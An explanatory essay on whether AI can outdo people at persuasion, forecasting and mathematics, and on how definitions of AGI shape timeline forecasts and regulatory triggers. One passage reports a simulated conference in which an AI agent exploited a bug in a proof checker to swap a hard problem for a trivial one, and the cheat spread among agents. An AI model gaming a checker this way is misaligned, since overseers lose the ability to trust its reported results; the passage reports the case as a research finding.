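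Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* explains that OpenAI's new method for 3-SAT is faster than exponential but still too slow to settle P versus NP. Trying every combination of 100 values takes 2^100 steps, about a million trillion trillion. A hypothetical method that needed 2 to the power of the square root of the number of values would take 1,024. For a million values, though, it would need 2^1,000 steps, which no computer could ever finish. Impagliazzo expects no immediate consequences for almost anybody outside his field. Still, AI has removed one of the barriers that people had expected to apply to all computers, however clever their programs.

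Chaotic systems such as weather are hard to predict because small errors in the starting measurements grow quickly. If the errors double every two days, measuring a thousand times more accurately adds only about 20 days to the forecast, since ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. A smarter forecaster with the same instruments would gain even less.

Experiments also take time, which is why Amodei expects even powerful AI to need years to transform biology. A superintelligence could save time by choosing better experiments and running many at once, though it couldn't make a five-year study of side effects take less than five years.

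Physics also limits computation, but the limit is far above what the human brain does. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, enough for roughly 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. Kurzweil estimated that matching the brain takes 10 quadrillion calculations a second, which allows about 700,000 erasures for each calculation. Even if a calculation needed several thousand erasures, an ideal computer could do roughly a hundred times the brain's work on the same power. A data center uses millions of times as much power as the brain.

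Even when a task has a limit that no intelligence can exceed, people may be far from it. No computer can play provably perfect chess, because the number of possible games is too large, but programs are rated hundreds of points above the best human players. To show that a superintelligence would have little advantage at a task, critics have to show that people already do it almost as well as anything could.

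Narayanan and Kapoor make that argument about forecasting and persuasion. They think that both involve a lot of unavoidable error, and that people are already close to the limit. They predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams with simple tools. Readers discussed this prediction on their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. They predict the same about persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, says that the evidence will refute both predictions.

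### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on persuasion. Its four experiments compared AI with increasingly skilled people. In the first three, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved opinion, compared with a non-political chat.

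| Persuader | Average shift in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for weeks and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Their coaching tool let them practice against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues compared 275 people with AI individually, and none was reliably more persuasive. AI also persuaded 48% of the people who initially opposed the policy, compared with 24 to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders.

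Speed appears to explain most of AI's lead over the coached debaters. The AI wrote about 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did only as well as the debaters, and its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

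This makes AI a modest example of Bostrom's speed superintelligence, with no sign that its arguments are better than a champion's, sentence for sentence. Its lead is real in text, where people can read a long reply quickly, but might shrink in speech, where listeners can't take in 294 words in a second. The lead also faded over the next five to ten months, as the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4.

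In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Conversations with AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and conversations with professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence, even though the canvassers' firm had raised money for the same charity for years. The experiments contradict the broader idea that skilled people persuade about as well as anything could. They don't test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion, because giving pennies to a good cause is hardly acting against one's own interests.

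### Forecasting

Forecasting has a ceiling that a formula can describe. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If an event's chance is *p*, given everything anyone could know at the time, and a forecaster says *q*, the average score is

p × (1 − p) + (q − p)².

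No forecaster can reduce the first part. For an event with a 70% chance, a perfect forecaster has an average squared error of 0.21, and one who says 60% has an average of 0.22. Badly wrong forecasts are easy to improve, but good ones have little room left. Nobody knows exactly how much, because nobody can observe the true probability *p*.

Ordinary forecasters are far from the limit of forecasting skill. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which "superforecasters", the people with the best records, could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead.

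AI systems now do about as well as the superforecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems' accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. One, from the company Cassi AI, was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets. In September, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament with hundreds of entrants.

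One weakness of the comparison with superforecasters is that the institute last collected their predictions in 2024 and has used statistics to extend the comparison since then. *Not So Fast* (2026), from the superforecasters' own firm, Good Judgment, objects that AI is being compared with people who stopped taking part two years ago. The firm has an obvious interest in the matter, but the institute also acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable over time.

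There is also some evidence that AI has reached the ceiling that Narayanan and Kapoor described. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price along with each market question. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) tested whether any of the benchmark's 527 forecasters, human or AI, had beaten that price, and found none that had after allowing for the number of tests. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

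*Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, estimates that AI can do a week of his research in half an hour. If so much extra research only brings AI level with the best people, something other than the amount of research may limit accuracy on these forecasting questions. But the author doesn't think AI is close to its own ceiling, and he lists mistakes that developers could fix, such as failing to read some web pages and missing connections that people would make.

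One developer of an AI forecasting system turned $35 into $1.94 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months, but with so many people betting, some will get rich by luck. So far, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has held up better than their view of persuasion. AI has caught up with trained people at forecasting, but nobody has shown that it is far ahead.

### Mathematics

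AI is further ahead of people in mathematics than in forecasting or persuasion. OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations shows that a smooth outside force can make a simulated fluid "blow up", or reach infinite speed in a finite time. In early November, AI proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones on most inputs to certain problems. On November 20, the mathematicians Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released a stronger Navier–Stokes result, in which the fluid blows up with no outside force.

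Alpöge also released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that day, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, describes where a certain function equals zero. The locations of those zeros determine how closely mathematicians can estimate the number of primes up to a given size. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) reports that two groups of Lean experts announced their "full confidence" in it a day later.

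No person had proved the Riemann hypothesis in 167 years. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had suggested about a month earlier that an AI proof might come in 2050. By Genewein and colleagues' standard, the proof is the closest thing in history to a superhuman result, since a whole field had worked on the problem for far more than ten years. It wasn't quite the test they describe, though, because only a few mathematicians worked on the hypothesis at any one time and they didn't coordinate. Claude also had help from a mathematician, Levent Alpöge. thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes his account of how he steered Claude toward combining two ideas, after which it "far outpaced" him. Another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, has an unfinished draft of more than 900 pages for a different proof.

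Genewein and colleagues discuss the possibility that AI will stop short of the greatest discoveries because models learn from human writing and may be able to recombine human concepts but not form new ones. A model trained only on texts from before Newton would probably not arrive at general relativity. OpenAI's October proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, partly supports this argument. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, found that it used many ideas that people had toyed with but never put together. But at first glance, he thought the proof of the full hypothesis was completely different.

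Alpöge's description is somewhere in between. He traces the argument to an older method by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov, but credits Claude with a step that he thought would make other mathematicians fall out of their chairs. Mathematicians will need time to settle how new the ideas are. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that James Maynard, another Oxford mathematician, said no human fully understands the proof yet.

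### When answers can be checked

A computer can check whether a Lean proof is valid without anybody reading it, so an AI system can try thousands of approaches, throw away the failures and learn from the successes. Yudkowsky concluded from the Riemann proof that the same methods should make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", which he thinks includes making better AI. *Understanding AI* raises the opposite possibility, that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

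The record so far fits Yudkowsky's view in part:

| Task | How people check the result | Best AI compared with the best people, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Play the game | Far ahead |
| Proofs | A program checks each step | Ahead on many open problems |
| Persuasion by text | Ask people before and after | Ahead |
| Forecasts for the next few months | Wait for the outcome | About level |
| Choosing and carrying out research | Experts grade the work | Behind in Epoch AI's trials |
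| Forecasts for decades ahead | Wait decades | Unknown |

Easy checking is neither necessary nor sufficient for AI to do well at a task. Persuasion is slow to test, because each trial takes a person about 15 minutes, yet AI is ahead of people because it can write so much so quickly. Counting the steaming mugs in a photograph is easy to check, but models make mistakes that few people would. Easy checking helps most when a task also allows unlimited practice and needs nothing from the physical world, as with proofs and chess.

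Researchers can sometimes make a task easier to check. Forecasting companies give their systems only the information available on some past date, ask about events that have since happened, and see which settings would have produced the best forecasts. Questions about cause and effect are harder to check, since nobody can rerun an election with a different winner and compare the economy. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute is working on this problem with Freeciv, a strategy game about building a civilization. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing, and check whether an AI correctly forecast the effect. Success in the game would be only weak evidence that an AI can forecast real economies, but failure would be a reason to doubt that it can.

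About a year earlier, the institute found that AI systems were much worse at "if this happens, how likely is that?" questions than at ordinary ones. The experts Astral Codex Ten consulted still thought the systems were behind the best people. This matters for superintelligence because most important decisions, such as whether to pass a law or start a war, depend on such questions.

Automatic checkers can also fail. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated conference in which AI agents had to prove harder and harder conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents reported the cheating to the organizers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating.

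Genewein and colleagues think this kind of problem could stall self-improvement. Developers can easily measure whether a new training method uses less computing power. It is much harder to measure whether the resulting system is more generally intelligent, because nobody has designed a practical test of general ability above the human level, and people can't reliably grade work they don't understand.

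## How the definition chosen changes forecasts and rules

A forecast of when AGI will arrive depends on what the forecaster counts as AGI and how fast they expect AI to improve. Headlines usually give only the year, so forecasters can seem to disagree when they expect the same events, or to agree when they expect very different ones. Anyone who writes a rule for advanced AI faces a similar choice, because the rule needs a specific trigger.

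### Two questions, 69 years apart

In fall 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI venues. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. For full automation of labor, which applies the same test to occupations, it gave a 50% chance by 2116 (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

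Earlier surveys also found a gap between forecasts for all tasks and for all occupations. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) surveyed 352 researchers. They thought AI had even odds of being able to do all tasks by about 2061, but that reaching even odds for all occupations would take 122 years. In the 2022 survey, the dates were 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations.

Grace and colleagues don't know why the questions about tasks and occupations produced different forecasts, but they suggest several reasons. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents were asked when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then to name a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Some may also have pictured more physical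 work when they read "occupation", or considered adoption, which both questions told them to ignore.

The series of examples probably matters most, because somebody who has just imagined a robot surgeon has a specific obstacle in mind, while "every task" is abstract. An expectation of disruption could hardly add 69 years unless respondents thought a catastrophe was likely. The jobs they expected to be automated last also suggest that such intuitions are unreliable, since the most common category was computer and mathematical work, where AI has since made some of its fastest progress.

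The wording of the question changed forecasts even when the definition stayed the same. Half of the respondents named the years in which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For machines that could do every task, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years and the second group's within 34. The published date of 2047 gives both groups equal weight because nobody knows which way of asking is more accurate.

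### What the 2026 forecasts predict

Shane Legg separates two targets that other people both call AGI. In the Google DeepMind podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), he described "minimal AGI" as an agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do, and "full AGI" as covering everything human minds have achieved, including new theories in physics and great symphonies. He said he often finds that people who forecast a different date for AGI are using a different definition, and that he sometimes agrees with them about what will happen.

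Legg would test for minimal AGI in two stages. The system first has to match typical human performance on every task in a large collection. A team with full access to its inner workings then spends a month or two looking for any ordinary cognitive task it fails, and a single failure disqualifies it. Under this rule, minimal AGI arrives when the system no longer fails any ordinary cognitive task, which could be long after its average performance passes the human level. In September 2026, Legg still gave minimal AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. In late November he gave a provisional 65% chance that it would arrive before 2028.

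Demis Hassabis runs the same company but sets a higher standard. His definition from Davos in January 2026, quoted in Marcus's *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (2026), required all human cognitive capabilities, up to Einstein's physics and Picasso's art, as well as physical skills. He thought such a system was five to ten years away. By October he expected AGI in two to three years. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) describes the October target as the full range of human cognitive abilities and doesn't mention physical ones, so his forecast may have shortened partly because the target became easier. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), Hassabis has also admitted using some urgent language to make governments and the public take AGI more seriously.

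His proposed "Einstein Test" would train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Legg wouldn't require this for minimal AGI, because almost no human could do it. The test would also be hard to run properly. Far less text survives from before 1911 than developers use to train a modern model, and a single later document in the training data could reveal the answer. Einstein had also published some of his key ideas about gravity by 1911, so the training data would already contain a large hint.

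Headlines could report both Hassabis's and Legg's forecasts as "AGI around 2028", which would hide a disagreement. Legg's date is for "minimal AGI", while Hassabis's target is close to what Legg calls full AGI. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that Legg expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. Unless Legg has since shortened that interval, Hassabis is more optimistic by several years.

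The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will reach milestones that the project defined itself. On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher, which could replace all of a leading company's human researchers, would likely arrive in 2027. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that TED-AI, which matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

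The latest date comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which surveyed a panel of AI experts in April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and that costs at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and expected this to happen in 2050 if it did. Superforecasters on the panel said 2047.

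The 2050 date is the year by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving, assuming it arrives at all. If there is an 80% chance of AGI this century, the overall chance by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. Experts put the 75% point of the same conditional forecast at 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. These estimates are approximate because the institute took the median of each answer separately.

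| Forecaster | What has to exist | When |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | An agent with no ordinary cognitive weakness that testers can find | 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis | The full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| Lifland and colleagues | A replacement for all of an AI company's researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | A match for the best experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
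| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if this century |
| Grace and colleagues' respondents (2023) | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | Even odds by 2047 |

### Different targets or different beliefs

Two AGI forecasts can differ partly because they define the term differently. In an invented example, forecaster A expects AI to match a typical person in 2028 and the full human range in 2032, while forecaster B expects these events in 2031 and 2040. If A uses "AGI" for the first event and B uses it for the second, their AGI forecasts appear to be 12 years apart, although they differ by three years on the first event and eight on the second.

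If B adopted A's definition, the gap would shrink to 3 years, so 9 of the 12 years would be due to definition. If A adopted B's definition, the gap would be 8 years, and only 4 would be due to definition. Neither split is more correct. They differ because A expects faster progress than B does, which brings the events named by the two definitions closer together. The choice of definition therefore changes the date much less for people who expect AI to improve very fast. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, expects a superhuman AI researcher to lead to TED-AI quickly, so on that view it hardly matters which of them a forecast uses.

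Definitions explain little of the largest gap in the table. TED-AI has to match the best experts, a harder standard than the 90th percentile, yet Lifland and colleagues think it may exist two decades before the panel's date. The panel's conditions about price, sale and majority agreement could add a few years, but not twenty, so most of the gap must come from different beliefs about progress. Timing may explain part of it, since the panel answered six months earlier, before the evidence that most influenced Lifland and colleagues. That evidence was an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic's progress was about twice its historical rate, mostly because of help from AI.

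Forecasts also differ when people use the same definition. Zvi accepts the definition of a superhuman AI researcher and thinks the chance of one arriving in 2027 is somewhat under 50%. Lifland and colleagues also get different dates from their own methods. Extending the recent growth in how much AI helps researchers gives mid-2028, while their full model, adjusted to fit METR's estimate, gives February 2027.

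Comparing one person's forecasts over time also keeps the definition fixed. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines (2026)* tracks individuals because a group's average can change just from different people joining. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in early 2026, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Since he was forecasting the same milestone, the shift must reflect a change in his beliefs.

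Forecasters were badly wrong about when the Riemann hypothesis would be proved, even though nobody disputes what counts as a proof. A week before the proof appeared, they expected it in 2035, according to a remark by Yudkowsky that thezvi quotes. Researchers in the 2023 survey expected AI to take 27 years to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, but it took three. Sarma and colleagues likewise conclude that definitions cause some of the disagreement about AGI, but that people with the same training, employer and data still predict very different dates.

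How well AI's success on tidy, well-specified tasks carries over to messy work is an open factual question. In 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), Rob Wiblin counts it among the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. The best attempts to measure the difference are unusual experiments, including a real café and a real shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

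The recent record favors the faster forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI researchers also underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. This is a good reason to expect the panel's date to move earlier, but it doesn't show that the leaders are right in their predictions about whole occupations, which are much harder to score.

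### Two Metaculus questions

Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids arguments about the word "AGI" by listing what a system must do. Its two best-known AGI questions use different lists.

| | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a text-based Turing test | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges trying to catch it |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, and a good score on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American college entrance exam | 90% on average across a large set of exam questions in many subjects, and 90% on interview-level programming problems |
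| Acting | Learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge in under 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, using a robot |

A single system has to meet every condition in its column, so one that could do every office job would still fail the second question if it couldn't attach a small wheel. Because most of the exam conditions look easy for the models of late 2026, the forecast date for that question now depends mainly on when forecasters expect robots to handle small parts.

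To stop a system from simply memorizing the SAT, the first question allows fewer than ten past exams in its training data. Frontier models train on much of the public web, so they have almost certainly seen more than that. A model could therefore answer every SAT question correctly and still not qualify, while a judge who ignored the condition would resolve the question early. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasts on these two questions had moved from about 50 years away to about five by 2025, including the robotics requirement. Any such forecast is partly a guess about how someone will interpret the rules. Astral Codex Ten complains that people who bet on forecasting questions constantly exploit the wording of the resolution criteria.

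### Writing a question that someone can settle

"Will AGI arrive by 2030?" has no answer that everyone would accept, because the term "AGI" leaves parts of its meaning open. A forecaster can replace it with a question that has such an answer by specifying each of those parts. The choices below are invented examples.

| Part | A possible choice | How another choice would change the date |
|---|---|---|
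| Tasks | A private random sample of 400 projects from 20 office occupations, each 5 to 40 hours of work that a client paid for in 2026 | Adding plumbing and nursing would make the date wait for robots |
| People compared | Professionals with five years' experience, who do the same projects | Using untrained adults would make it much earlier |
| Conditions | The same files and software as the professionals, no human help, and a cost no higher than their fee | Letting a person correct the AI's work would make it earlier |
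| Pass mark | Work at least as good as the professional's on half of the projects | Requiring every project would make it much later |
| Judges | Two specialists per project who don't know which work is the AI's, chosen by an organization with no stake in AI companies | Graders from the AI's developer might make it earlier |
| Deadline | On sale by December 31, 2029, with results by June 30, 2030 | An earlier deadline lowers the probability |

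Testing the AI on more projects reduces the role of chance. If its true success rate were 50%, its score on 400 projects would usually fall between 45 and 55%. On 40 projects it could fall anywhere from 35 to 65%, so luck would decide the answer far more often. The question also needs a rule for what happens if nobody pays for the test. Counting that as "no" would make the forecast partly a bet on funding, so canceling the question is better.

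Forecasters could start from the Remote Labor Index, a similar existing test in which Claude Fable 5 matched the professionals on 15.8% of projects. Some people would still deny that a system that passed was an AGI, because the question doesn't test whether it can learn a new job or see reliably. But the question avoids the term "AGI" so that it can be answered by a known date.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel settles its AGI question by a vote of its members. This avoids specifying every detail, but members then have to predict one another's opinions. A forecast that 30% of them will report rapid progress doesn't mean there is a 30% chance of rapid progress. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, the institute revised its first report because of an error in framing a question of this type.

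The same survey included a much narrower question about METR's time horizon, which is how long human experts take on the software tasks that an AI completes 80% of the time. The best model's time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The panel could see within weeks that its forecast was probably too low, but it may not learn for decades whether its AGI date was wrong.

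### What triggers the rules

Rules for advanced AI also name targets, and the main American examples don't use the term "AGI".

| Rule | What it applies to | Term it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025) | Any development of superintelligence | "Superintelligence" |
| Anthropic's safety policy | A doubling of the rate of AI progress, observed or expected | None for the general level of ability |
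| California's SB 53 | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for companies with over $500 million in annual revenue | "Frontier model" |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, also with over $500 million in revenue | "Frontier model" |

The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. It describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. A ban on development has to work before such a system exists, so no test of a finished system can trigger it. A company could truthfully deny that any of its models met the definition until it had already trained one that did.

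People also use the word "superintelligence" loosely. After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, said that superintelligence was arriving, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*. One proof falls far short of "essentially all cognitive tasks", but if a law banned superintelligence without defining it, lawyers could argue about such remarks for years.

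Anthropic's threshold concerns the speed of research. The 2025 version of its policy set the threshold at two years of progress in one year, measured at the average rate of 2018 to 2024. Anthropic estimated that effective computing grew 35-fold a year at that rate, so the threshold was roughly a thousandfold increase in one year. In a securities filing of November 10, 2026, it announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on the models it expected to build, not on what it had observed in current ones.

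METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. That baseline is different from the 2018–2024 one.

SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents within 15 days. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires reports within 72 hours. Coverage under both laws depends mainly on the scale of training and the company's revenue, which officials can check without measuring intelligence. SB 53 also defines the catastrophes it is meant to prevent, such as a model contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, and the definition applies whether or not the model is generally intelligent.

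### Specific thresholds or broad words

The main advantage of a specific threshold is that people can tell when AI has reached it. OpenAI and Microsoft never managed to ensure this with the AGI clause in their contract. Specific thresholds also suit systems with uneven abilities. A model that could help somebody build a biological weapon would be dangerous even if it couldn't count the people in a photograph, and a rule that applied only to AGI would not cover it. Sarma and colleagues suggest events that should prompt governments to reconsider their plans, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks or automating more than half of AI research.

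The second of these triggers, though "specific", can still be measured in more than one way. Suppose AI writes 90% of a laboratory's code, but the researchers there had spent only a fifth of their time coding. AI has then automated most of the code but only about 18% of the researchers' hours, so the trigger has fired by the first measure and not by the second.

Specific thresholds also go out of date. If algorithms keep improving at the rate Genewein and colleagues estimate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need about a ninth of that in two years, and a developer could then build an equally capable one without reaching SB 53's threshold. According to Zvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI has suggested pacing development by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in ten would have a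 perplexity of 10. Perplexity tracks ability more directly than the amount of computing used does, but OpenAI's figures are for base models, which have not yet been trained to reason and use tools, so a laboratory could make its systems far more capable without changing the number.

Broad terms are better at covering dangers that nobody has listed. Zvi, writing about AI's recent advances against cryptography, argues that AI will gain abilities people hadn't considered in advance, and that any fixed list of what it will do starts from a bad premise. Broad terms also make a rule's purpose clearer to the public. A campaign against "models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations" would leave most people wondering what the problem was. Laws already use vague terms such as "reasonable care", which courts interpret case by case, but that works poorly when the first case could be a catastrophe.

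The sensible arrangement is to use the broad term for the goal and a measurable trigger for each duty, and to revise the triggers on a fixed schedule as they go out of date. Someone must have the authority to revise them. Aguilera Briones argues that people should examine who wrote a definition, who profits from the verdict, who certifies it and who can change it as carefully as the definition itself. Anthropic chose its own threshold, holds most of the evidence about its own progress, and was the one to announce that it had crossed the threshold. METR's estimate was an outside check, but METR could make it only because Anthropic gave it access to internal data.
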